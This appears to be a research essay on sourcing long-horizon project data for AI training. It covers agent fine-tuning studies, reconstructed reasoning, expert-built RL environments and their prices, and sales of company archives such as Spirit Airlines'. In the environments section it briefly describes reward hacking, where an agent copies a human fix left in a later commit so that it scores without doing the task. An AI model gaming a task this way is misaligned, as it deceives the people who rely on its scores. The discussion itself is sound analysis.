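*daVinci-Agency* attributes the gains to the real logic of software development, which the links between requests preserve. The comparison with time-ordered chains gives this some support, because those chains also contained several requests each but lowered the average score below the untrained model's, mainly because customer service got worse. However, the time-ordered chains did slightly better than the linked ones on DS-1000 and SciCode, and the two training sets differed in size.

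The comparison with single requests is harder to interpret. Training on them cut the SWE-bench score from 0.608 to 0.166. A lack of long-term structure in the data can't explain the drop, because most SWE-bench tasks are single repairs and the model scored much higher without any of this data. Something in the samples must have damaged the model. Fine-tuning on 66,000 samples from SWE-smith, a dataset of single tasks in environments built from repositories, also lowered the score, to 0.404. A fair test would need single-request samples of the same quality and total length as the linked chains.

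The grading stage seems to matter at least as much as the links. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.6 with and without the filter, using 1,181 tasks each time. The SWE-bench score fell to 0.090 without the filter and rose to 0.618 with it. The Toolathlon score with the filter was 0.144, slightly lower than with no extra training, so the large gain on Toolathlon didn't appear with every filtered dataset built this way.

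The filter depends on human work, because the grader compares the agent's code with code that a project adopted. This makes it less of a problem that the grader and the agent are the same model. But the grader reads the code without running it, so it may miss the same mistakes the agent missed. It may also reject a good solution that differs too much from the human one. For example, if the billing engineer's final code were the reference, an agent that found a third way to keep billing online could get a low score.

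GLM-4.6 produced the trajectories, so they include errors that the agent made and then corrected, but not the human developers' false starts. The tasks also reveal decisions that took people time to reach. For the billing project, a model that had read the final code would probably write a task like "move customers in batches while both databases run". The agent would then practice carrying out that plan and would never face the choice that took the engineer 40 hours. The overview at the start also divides the work into stages that the developers may have worked out only as they went along. Each stage starts from the real project's code, which limits how far the agent can drift from what the developers did.

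Other models gained little from the data. The average score rose from 0.280 to 0.292 for Qwen3-32B, a smaller Chinese model, and from 0.164 to 0.168 for the smallest model tested. The smaller models may have gained less because they were imitating GLM-4.6, while GLM-4.6 was learning from its own successes. Some scores fell, including GLM-4.6's on the airline tasks.

Some scores rose by up to 8% in relative terms when the researchers added further requests to successful trajectories, extending them from an average of 59,000 tokens to 85,000. But in their command-line experiment, Dang and colleagues found that models trained on very long trajectories tended to keep working when they should have stopped. GLM-4.6 showed no sign of this problem after training on the linked chains, since it used about 114,000 fewer tokens per SWE-bench task.

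No chain has more than five pull requests, because the agent succeeded too rarely on longer ones. A stronger agent could complete longer chains, and there are plenty of pull requests to build them from. But the method keeps only successful attempts, so it can't produce examples of a month-long project until an agent can finish one with this much guidance.

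## Whether finished work and written retrospectives teach how projects are run

Most published work, whether a report, a novel or a company's program, appears once, in its final form, without a revision history. A model can learn how people made it only by inferring the process from the product or by reading what they wrote about the work elsewhere.

### What a finished text reveals about its making

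Pretraining gives a model some reason to infer the process. Call the text X, and call the thoughts and attempts behind it Z. The probability of the text is a sum over all the processes that could have led to it:

p(X) = Σ_Z p(Z) × p(X | Z)

A model that captures which processes are common and what each tends to produce will predict tokens better than one that captures only which words go together. For example, an odd definition on page two of a mathematical proof is less surprising to a reader who suspects the author ran into a problem on page nine and went back to fix it.

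However, this works only for events that affected the text, and the abandoned billing design didn't affect the published code. Bayes' rule gives the odds between a history with that design, Z₁, and one without it, Z₂:

p(Z₁ | X) / p(Z₂ | X) = [p(Z₁) / p(Z₂)] × [p(X | Z₁) / p(X | Z₂)]

If a project that began with a failed design and one that began with a working design were equally likely to end in the same code, reading that code would not change the odds of either history. A model would have to learn from other texts how often engineers begin with a design that fails.

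### What people write about their own projects

Some of those other texts are very detailed, especially those written during the work. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help prove a theorem in blog comments. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (Gowers and Nielsen, 2009) reports about 800 comments by 27 people over 37 days, and readers can still follow how the participants took up ideas and dropped them. When Meta trained the language model OPT-175B, it published the team's logbook, which covers about two months of crashes, restarts and changes of settings. The programmer John Carmack posted frequent work notes while making the video game Quake, and a few chemists keep their laboratory notebooks online. These are real project records, but very few people document their work this way.

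People more often write about a project afterwards than during it, usually because something went wrong or became famous. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, deleted the main database, believing it was the backup copy. The company's public post-mortem explains that mistaken belief, which no version of the code would show, but it covers hours of work instead of weeks. Memoirs cover longer periods. James Watson's *The Double Helix* (1968) describes the wrong, three-chain model of DNA that he and Francis Crick built in 1951, which their famous 1953 paper doesn't mention.

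Technical reports occasionally include failures too. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traced how eight machine learning ideas developed. It found two abandoned approaches in the 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-R1, along with the reasons for dropping them.

### Why these accounts are incomplete

People can't write down everything they know how to do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Someone can recognize a face among thousands without being able to explain how. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a new type of laser. None had succeeded using written sources alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. A language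 model has only the written sources, although it can read far more of them than any laboratory could.

Papers also change the order of the work they report. In a 1963 radio talk, *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the usual order of a paper misrepresents scientific thinking. The methods and results come before the interpretation, as if the scientists had collected facts without expecting anything. Medawar said that scientists actually start with a hypothesis, which determines what they look for.

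One of Li and Chen's cases shows how much can be lost this way. A team wanted a program to describe tables in sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. It first tried a network that switches between composing words and copying them from the table. The network copied reasonably well but wrote ungrammatical sentences, so the team concluded that copying was the easy part and looked for a source of fluent language. The language model GPT-2 had just come out, and when the team reread the paper about the original network, it realized it could replace the composing half with GPT-2 and keep the copying half. Someone who knew only the test scores might also have thought of using GPT-2, but would probably not have kept the copying half.

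Li and Chen name three obstacles to recovering a project's history from a paper: papers rarely give the order of events, only the researchers know their reasons, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Code versions and experiment logs can help establish the order, but no comparable record can confirm the reasons.

People also tend to remember their predictions as closer to what happened than they were. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher figures than they had for events they believed had happened. An engineer who writes about the billing project a year later may likewise remember doubting the one-night switch from the start.

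Many failures are never written up. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 planned experiments, including those that were never published. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null results. A model trained on published papers would therefore overestimate how often ideas work.

### Papers compared with decision histories

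In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finished papers teach less about running a project than the project's history does. They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and found 599 whose code repositories had a usable history from before publication. A language model grouped the commits into 13,271 decisions, such as trying a new method or adding a dataset. The project teams later replaced 12.1% of these decisions and abandoned another 11.5% without a replacement. The real shares are probably higher, because the data doesn't include ideas that nobody committed as code.

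Another model then wrote general advice on how to proceed with a project, based on 19 of the histories. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was given this advice and the first one, two or three decisions from each of 134 other projects, and predicted the next decision. A judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for how closely it matched the part of the project the researchers changed next and the kind of change they made.

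| Advice given to the predicting model | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| From finished papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| From histories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| From histories in the real order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

Advice from finished papers helped with the second decision of a project but not with the third or fourth, and on average it was no better than no advice. Advice from the histories did better because they kept the decisions in order, which papers usually don't. The histories also consisted of the same kind of short decision summaries that the model had to predict, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since the shuffled histories contained the same summaries and barely helped.

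However, a prediction scores well in this test if it resembles what the researchers did, even if they were making a mistake. The model also received the advice as text in its context window, so the result doesn't show what training on millions of papers would do. Even the best average score is well below 4.

### Reconstructing the reasoning behind a text

Several groups have tried to supply the missing process by having a language model write it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* does this in three steps:

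1. Software divides each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a chunk and the text before it, and writes down background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the chunk.
3. The model in training sees these thoughts sometimes before the chunk and sometimes after it. It thus learns both to continue from thoughts to text and to infer thoughts from text.

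*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* describes a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on mathematical web pages with latent thoughts added. The model solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Training without the thoughts gave a score of 5.7% when the same pages were repeated many times and 11.2% when new pages were used instead. Training on paraphrases of the pages with added reasoning gave 19.4%.

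After starting with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, the model could also improve by writing its own. For each chunk of text (X), it wrote four candidate sets of thoughts (Z) and selected one at random, with probability proportional to p(Z, X) / q(Z | X). The numerator favors thoughts that are simple and make the text predictable. The denominator is the probability that the model would write those thoughts on seeing the text, so dividing by it favors good explanations that the model would rarely write. Scores on MATH rose over three rounds of this.

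Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, applied a similar idea to stories, essays and other writing that a program can't mark as right or wrong. A model first drafts a plan z for a finished text y that answers a request x. It then rewrites the plan one segment at a time, several versions each, and keeps whichever version makes the finished text most predictable:

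z* = argmin_z PPL(y | x, z)

PPL stands for perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. The researchers made 20,000 plans and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them, along with existing examples of reasoning about mathematics, code and science. The model scored 91.3 on a benchmark for very long texts, compared with 82.9 without the plans and 83.2 with the first drafts of the plans. Nearly all the gain on this benchmark therefore came from rewriting the first drafts.

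In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to simulate an expert reading a document, rather than to recover the writer's thoughts, and added the result to the end of the document. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with these additions and one without. The additions raised the score on school mathematics problems from 19.2% to 50.1%, although that model was trained on only about a third as many documents. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a later variant that places the generated thoughts within the text instead of after it.

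*Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to simulate the writing of whole projects, about 300,000 code repositories in all. One simulated agent planned each project and others wrote the files. Software then replaced each simulated file with the real one, and the same kind of search as for the writing plans improved the agents' reasoning. Training on these simulations gave some small gains over training on the plain code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the score rose from 34.8% to 37.2%, or four more problems. In a separate test of skills that agents need, the score for planning bug fixes rose from 37.0 to 38.7, but the score for open-ended research plans fell from 16.1 to 10.4.

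*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) reconstructs how a researcher might get from a broad question to a research proposal. One model works forward from the question, searching the literature and taking notes, without seeing the final proposal. A second model, which has seen the proposal, sends back steps that reveal the answer too early, invent evidence or drift off the subject. The searches exclude anything published after a cutoff date. This process produced 1,170 trajectories, but Guo reports no experiment in which training on them improved an agent.

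| Method | What the model reconstructed | Length | What the checks compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent thoughts | Reasoning behind about eight sentences | 2.3 tokens for each token of text | The text itself, when the model chose among its own thoughts |
| Reverse-engineered reasoning | A plan for one piece of writing | One continuous plan | The finished text |
| Thinking-augmented pretraining | A reader's thoughts about a document | About twice as long as the document | Nothing |
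| Simulated repositories | The writing of a small program | About 12,000 tokens on average, code included | The finished code |
| IdeaTrail | The path from a question to a proposal | About 73,000 tokens (median), mostly search results and documents | The final proposal and the sources found |

None of these checks involved asking the people who did the work or consulting their notes. *Structure Liberates* (2026) also has a model reconstruct how a paper grew out of the works it cites. It suggests that models can learn to recover authors' reasoning faithfully because the outcome is known. But knowing the outcome mainly establishes where the reasoning ended. Guo calls the problem "underdetermined" because many different lines of reasoning lead to the same proposal.

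### Useful habits and missing dead ends

A reconstruction can be useful even if it isn't true. In thinking-augmented pretraining, explanations from a simulated reader helped a model learn mathematics. In the experiment on writing, the prompts encouraged phrases such as "Wait, that's a bit..." to imitate second thoughts. When the researchers left these phrases out, the score on literary writing fell from 70.6 to 62.0. The model learned to reconsider a plan even though the writers almost certainly never had those exact second thoughts.

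But part of these gains may come from the skill of the model that wrote the thoughts. In thinking-augmented pretraining, that model was already very good at mathematics, so training on its explanations also meant learning from a stronger model. Nearly all the tests also use single problems or single pieces of writing, so they provide little evidence about projects that last weeks.

Dead ends are harder to reconstruct because the methods tend to remove them. A paragraph about the abandoned billing design would do little to make the final code more predictable, so searching for low perplexity gives no reason to add it. In the simulated repositories, the software inserts the real file whenever an agent writes one, so every file is correct immediately and no agent ever needs to start again. Guo keeps some rejected ideas in the trajectories but warns that the trajectories may still contain too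 little unsuccessful exploration and may converge more neatly than real research does.

Prompting the model for more failures would solve only part of the problem. It would probably invent typical ones, and it has no evidence of how long people persisted or what made them stop. An agent trained on dead ends described in a single paragraph might give up too early on a difficult approach, or fail to recognize a dead end that has already taken a week. To measure how many real failures the model misses, researchers could use the decision histories that Gong and colleagues collected, reconstructing those 599 projects from the papers alone and counting how many of the abandoned decisions reappear.

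## Paying experts to produce project records and training environments

AI companies that can't find project records can pay people to make them. An industry already sells professional expertise to these companies, mostly in two forms. One is recorded expert work, in which a professional does a task and hands over the result, sometimes with the steps and reasoning. The other is a training environment, in which an agent does the work and professionals write the tasks and a scoring method. A model trained on a recording of the billing project could imitate the engineer's four weeks of work. An environment built from the project would let agents attempt the move themselves, and it might not include any record of how the engineer did it.

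Environments have become the main growth area. In the recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, from Sequoia Capital, Brendan Foody, who runs the data company Mercor, says that buyers first wanted example answers and ratings of answers from large crowds, then turned to highly qualified experts around 2024, and later to environments. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for an Epoch AI article. They report that developers use environments mainly for RL and sometimes fine-tune models on the successful attempts. These attempts are records of work done by an AI agent rather than a person.

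### The sellers and their customers

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, it took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. That share is about two-thirds, according to a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

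Handshake, which started as a job site for college graduates, was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training by April 2026, up from at most $10 million twelve months before, The Information reports. Among older firms, Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI had $870 million, according to OODA Loop. Scale AI (2026) calls 2025 its best year so far. Turing, another established data provider, now sells environments too, as do more than 35 newer companies by SemiAnalysis's count. Mechanize, one startup in this business, argues that developers should buy fewer cheap tasks and more expensive ones.

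There are far fewer buyers than sellers of training data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, cites rough estimates that AI companies spent over $10 billion on training data that year, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. Those companies largely decide whether anyone gets paid to record a project lasting weeks.

### From an order to a finished environment

An order usually specifies a field of work, a type of task and a number of tasks, and the seller then recruits experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former journalist it calls Katya. An AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé on behalf of Mercor. The job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions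 that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". They paused the project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days later.

Environments require more preparation. Foody explains the process with a legal example:

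1. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project they worked on.
2. They outline a data room, meaning all the emails, messages and files that the people on such a project would have. AI models help to fill it in.
3. Software loads the documents into copies of ordinary office programs, which an agent can operate.
4. The lawyers write tasks. In one, the agent has to work out the maximum liability of an oil tanker company under a particular law.
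5. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the agent's answer.

Writing the rubric is difficult because the expert has to anticipate answers nobody has given yet. Foody gives the example of a slide deck, for which perhaps ten quite different versions would be good and dozens of mistakes are possible. Mercor tests a rubric by having a model attempt the task about ten times. People and software then check whether the rubric's scores match the quality of the attempts.

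The buyers Barber and Denain consulted worry most about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might find the human repair in a later commit that somebody forgot to remove. Tasks also can't be so hard that every attempt fails, so several buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and a second expert may have to check by solving it without seeing the answer. For a task the size of the billing project, that check would take another month of expert work.

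The seller delivers the environment as a software package that the buyer can run thousands of times. In a test that Foody describes, Mercor trained the Chinese model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 legal and similar tasks, using about $500,000 of computing. The model's corporate law score rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Mercor ran this test itself, but the model also improved on a separate benchmark without data rooms, so it probably learned more than the format of Mercor's tasks.

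### What the parts cost

Pay depends on the profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys in October. Handshake's experts in mathematics, physics and computer science earn $100 to $125 an hour, according to Sacra. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour.

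The prices of environments come mainly from Barber and Denain's sources, except for the website copies, which SemiAnalysis priced.

| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| A copy of a website for agents to practice on | About $20,000 |
| An accurate copy of a complex program such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| One task with its scoring method | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | Four to five times the ordinary price |
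| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Foody mentions buyers who pay $2,000 per task and others who may order 50,000 tasks a month. A customer who did both would spend $100 million a month, about what Mercor earned from all its customers in an average month in early 2026. Such large orders must therefore be rare, or their tasks must cost much less than $2,000.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* defends high task prices by comparing them with the cost of training runs. It estimates that developers will soon spend a few thousand dollars of computing on each task, and argues that saving a few hundred dollars on a badly made task would therefore waste more than it saved. However, Mechanize sells tasks, and it values computing at the price outside customers pay. Mercor's legal experiment used only about $280 of computing per task.

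### Whether any commissioned tasks last for weeks

Foody says that some of Mercor's tasks take people up to a month and others a few hours. But he says in the same talk that the industry needs to start building tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours, because developers mostly don't train agents on anything over ten hours. So month-long tasks may exist, but they are exceptions.

Prices also suggest that most of these tasks take experts less than a month. Foody puts the most expensive tasks at $10,000. If two-thirds of that went to an expert earning $150 an hour, it would cover 44 hours, or about one working week. For a month of work, the expert's pay alone would be $24,000. Some month-long tasks may sell for more than Foody's figure. Experts may also describe a month-long job they have already done instead of repeating it. A lawyer who once spent a month reviewing a company's contracts could write the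 scenario and rubric in a few days. An agent could practice on the resulting task, but it wouldn't include a record of how anyone did the month of work.

The longer tasks that Barber and Denain's sources describe are often modest. One founder's example of the future is an agent that works across several browser tabs and then submits something. Foody also points out that little current testing involves other people. Most people say that 60% or 70% of their tasks at work involve other people, compared with perhaps 1% of what evaluations measure. So in most environments, an agent would never have to find out from a finance team that customers pay at night.

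### Work that contractors bring from other jobs

A developer can ask experts for work they have already done instead of commissioning new work. On January 9, 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, partly through Handshake. Hills writes in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* that each upload pairs the original request, such as a manager's instructions, with what the contractor delivered. OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help contractors remove confidential information, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*.

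Hills describes the uploads as material for evaluating agents, whereas Outlook Business also mentions training. Both articles rely on WIRED, so neither is independent confirmation.

Either way, these uploads wouldn't supply the missing project records. For the billing project, they would consist of the manager's request and the final code. A model could usefully learn from them what people in real jobs ask for, but they would leave out the abandoned design and the meeting, as the public version does. The contractor's former employer may also own the files, a problem that companies selling their own archives largely avoid.

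### Recording engineers and whole teams

Kim proposes two ways to record the process itself. In the simpler one, an experienced engineer works on a real task while software records the screen, the commands and every action in the code editor. Within 30 minutes of finishing, the engineer watches the recording and explains what they were thinking, a method psychologists call stimulated recall. The buyer receives the recording, the explanation and the final code on one timeline, with notes at each point where the engineer ran a test.

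A developer could fine-tune a model on the engineer's steps in such a record, or pair the record with a model's attempt at the same task and train the model to prefer the engineer's version. The notes at each test could also help train a second model to score individual steps, so that an agent gets feedback before the end of a task. But most of the sessions Kim has in mind cover tasks of one to four hours, and a record of the billing project would need about 40 of them in a row.

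Kim's other proposal comes closer to a full project record. Four to six professionals, typically engineers plus a product manager, a designer and a data scientist, would work for a fictional company with a fictional product. They would spend one to three weeks on a loosely specified assignment, using ordinary chat, video and code-sharing tools that save everything. The record would link each chat discussion to the design document it led to, and the document to the code and its review. Because the company is fictional, it has no real customers or trade secrets to protect.

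If the billing project took place in a simulated company, the recording would include the meeting with the finance team, but somebody would first have to invent the customers who pay at night. In a real company, facts like this exist whether or not anyone has thought of them, and they often surprise the people in charge. Scenario writers can plan some surprises, but they will probably choose ones they have seen before.

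Kim's article is a position paper and reports no results. Kim suggests starting with fewer than ten simulated projects and letting a leading AI company test whether the data improves its models. Sellers would also have to predict the buyer's test scores before training starts, ideally to within one or two percentage points. That would be hard, since nobody has yet trained a model on this type of record.

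### How recording and AI assistance affect the work

People may behave differently when they know that software is recording them. An engineer might avoid a risky idea, or drop it sooner, so that other experts don't see it fail. The recording would then miss the failed attempts that finished products also leave out. The way people are paid also affects how they work. An hourly contractor has little reason to stop pursuing a hopeless approach, while someone on a fixed fee may never try a second one.

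Kim argues that asking people to explain their work afterwards changes their behavior much less than asking them to think aloud as they go, and produces richer explanations. Hindsight can still distort these explanations, because by the time engineers watch a debugging session they know where the fault was. Over several weeks, though, repeated recall has an advantage over a memoir or a final report. At the end of the first week, the billing engineer still believed that billing could stop for a night, so a recording from that day would preserve the reasons for the first design before anyone knew it would fail.

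Contractors can also let an AI system do the work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors weren't "just using LLMs". If a record meant to show human judgment consists mostly of a model's answers, the buyer is paying expert rates for something it could generate itself. Worse, a model's typical mistakes would appear in the data as an expert's choices.

But a ban on AI would make the records unrealistic, since engineers now use it routinely. Kim includes AI systems in the recordings to show when experts accept a suggestion and when they overrule it. Foody wants experts to use AI to fill data rooms but not to rely on it for rubrics. Foody says a model asked to list its own mistakes may get half of them wrong, which makes the scores too unreliable for training. Mercor has an obvious interest in saying that people remain necessary, but its rule that experts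 must supply the part the model can't yet do is sensible.

### What a large collection would cost

Kim estimates that a four-hour session with recall costs roughly $1,000. At that rate, a 160-hour project would cost $40,000, and 10,000 projects would cost $400 million. Recording a team of five for 160 hours on each project would bring the total to $2 billion. These figures are rough because Kim prices only single sessions. If engineers watched every recording at normal speed, a four-week project would take eight weeks of paid time.

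The largest AI companies could afford this. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about twice that in 2027. The 10,000 individual records would cost a little over 1% of the 2026 training budget, and the team records about 6%. But Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, and the individual records alone would cost up to 40% of that.

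Enough experts seem to be available too. The 10,000 individual projects would require 1.6 million hours of work, and Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. But most of them probably work part-time. Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, so they would average six to seven hours a week each. At that pace, the billing project would take about half a year. Buyers would have to hire people for months at a time, whereas Katya lost the job within days.

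Nobody knows how many records a model would need. The figure of 10,000 is only a round number, and using other numbers from research on long tasks gives very different cost estimates.

| Month-long records | Where the number comes from | Cost with one engineer each | Cost with teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | The number of trajectories that *daVinci-Agency* used to improve GLM-4.6 | $10 million | $48 million |
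| 10,000 | A round number | $400 million | $2 billion |
| 65,000 | Cotra's video-game example, if one data point in a million lasts a month | $2.6 billion | $13 billion |

Neither research figure is an estimate of what a model would need. The 239 trajectories were much shorter than a month of work, and researchers used them to refine an already capable agent. Cotra's formula is for learning by trial and error, which may take more examples than imitating detailed records. Kim hopes a small number of excellent records will be enough, as researchers have found it to be for teaching models to follow instructions.

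Finding out how much of this data a model needs would be expensive. Kim recommends that sellers train a small model on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 items and see how quickly it improves. With month-long records, even the smallest of these tests would cost $40 million. A pilot of nine simulated companies, each with five people working for three weeks, would cost about $1.4 million at the same hourly rate. It might show whether such data helps at all, but nine projects are far too few to show how much is needed.

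The total cost also depends on whether lessons from one profession carry over to others. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If each needed its own 10,000 month-long records, the cost would be $320 billion. If a model could learn when to give up on a plan from software projects and apply that to law or accounting, one collection might be enough for all of them.

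## Buying companies' past records, and the legal limits on using them

AI developers can also buy records of past work that wasn't done to produce training data. Office workers type much of what they do into programs that save it, so most companies hold partial records of years of projects. A market in these archives has developed since 2025. The archives appear to cost far less than commissioned recordings, but a seller often needs permission from people who have no reason to give it.

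### What an archive contains

A company's archive usually includes chat, email, calendars, documents, code and tickets (written requests for repairs or other help). Nearly every item has a date and an author, so a buyer can collect the items about one project and put them in order. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (朱, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the trade in such archives, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause in chat, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows the repair.

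The billing company's archive would show most of the four-week project, including the first design and the engineer's decision to drop it in week two. Nobody took minutes at the meeting that explains why, but the calendar places it just before the engineer dropped the design, so a careful reader would suspect a connection. If the company had recorded its video meetings, the archive might also contain the explanation. Mercor tries to buy such recordings, according to 朱.

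A developer can train a model to imitate such a record or build an environment from it, which Gizmodo calls a reinforcement learning gym. For the billing project, the builder might proceed like this:

1. Choose a moment in the project, such as the middle of week three, and load everything the company had written by then into copies of its chat, email and file programs.
2. Remove anything that gives away what happened next.
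3. Write a task based on what the engineer had to do at that point, which was to find out why some invoices didn't match.
4. Use the later records to write the scoring method. They show that 312 invoices were off by one cent, so a program can check whether the agent's correction fixes all of them.

The company's own files replace the data room that Mercor's lawyers otherwise have to write. But the files cover only what people did. If the agent asks the finance team a question that the engineer never asked, the builder has no real answer and must generate one with a model.

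### Sales by start-ups and brokers

In spring 2026 SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, opened Asset Hub, a marketplace for their data. One of its customers, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of chat messages, tickets and email, according to a Forbes excerpt in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. By October Asset Hub had handled over 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. That would be a steep rise from the first hundred or so deals, which brought in just over $1 million, or about $10,000 each, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*.

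Mercor also approaches start-ups that are about to be acquired. It contacted Warmly, a maker of AI agents, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that Warmly's chief executive received four such offers and refused them all. HubSpot said it had bought Warmly for its staff and that the deal included no data.

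Brokers have also begun writing to other companies. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarizes an investigation of their emails. In some of them, brokers said that AI companies spend more than $45 billion on private data. That is over four times the rough estimate for all training data in 2025, and a sales pitch is a poor source for such a number. The broker Protege says its own transactions rose from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026.

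Handshake has approached individual professionals directly. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (2026) describes how the company asked a journalist for all the material behind one story, from the pitch through the drafts and the editor's changes to any later correction. Handshake called this progression the most useful thing a newsroom has, and said it wanted the documents to test how well AI handles professional work. Unlike most archives, these documents would already be sorted by project.

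| What the seller would hand over | Price |
|---|---|
| Documents behind one news story, at least 50 | $1,000 offered |
| Files and chat of a small cryptocurrency start-up | Probably about $15,000 |
| The same start-up's code | About $25,000 |
| One company's data in SimpleClosure's earlier deals | $10,000–$100,000 |
| Warmly's chat, code history, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 offered |
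| Internal files, in the brokers' emails that WIRED reviewed | $350,000–$1.8 million offered, with one mention of $2 million |

The range for SimpleClosure's earlier deals comes from Forbes, as reported by TechSpot. Size explains only part of these differences. Nick Heiner, who runs the environment business at Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's varied, detailed chat history can be worth more than another's chat, email and calendars combined.

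Nobody has publicly demonstrated the value of these archives. MIT Technology Review found that no company has released tests comparing models trained on them with models trained on alternatives, though AI companies may have run such tests privately. Demand is rising, and SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, speaks of "a feeling of a gold rush". This suggests that buyers see some benefit, but they could also be buying early because they expect prices to rise or the law to tighten.

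*Whale Fall* also questions whether the records of failed companies are good preparation for succeeding in business. This matters most if a developer trains a model to imitate the records. It matters less if the developer uses them to build a training environment, because the agent is then scored on its own work. A start-up can also run its projects well and still fail because too few people want its product. Records of abandoned projects could even be useful if they explain why people gave up.

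### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest publicly known sale was of data from Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost airline that entered bankruptcy for the second time in August 2025 and stopped flying in May 2026. According to *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*, by the bankruptcy lawyers Lowenthal and Black (2026), the airline's list of assets for sale included airport slots, flight simulators, spare engines and a vague category of "other intangible assets". On August 14 Google won an auction for the company's data with a bid of $10 million. Mercor came second with $7.5 million.

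PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reviewed the court filings. Spirit's data included nearly every type of record that the billing company kept.

| Part of the billing record | What Spirit offered for sale |
|---|---|
| Saved versions of the code | 372,585 commits in 516 repositories |
| A colleague's review | 43,170 pull requests with their comments |
| Test logs | Results of automated tests |
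| Design documents | About 38 million stored files |
| Chat | 500 million Microsoft Teams records |
| Questions and fault reports | 667,563 IT tickets |
| The meeting with the finance team | Calendars, and any of 100 million emails that mentioned it |

The sale also covered the editing histories of contracts, which would show how negotiations developed. Spirit left out its 97.5 million customer profiles, along with customer service chats and recorded calls.

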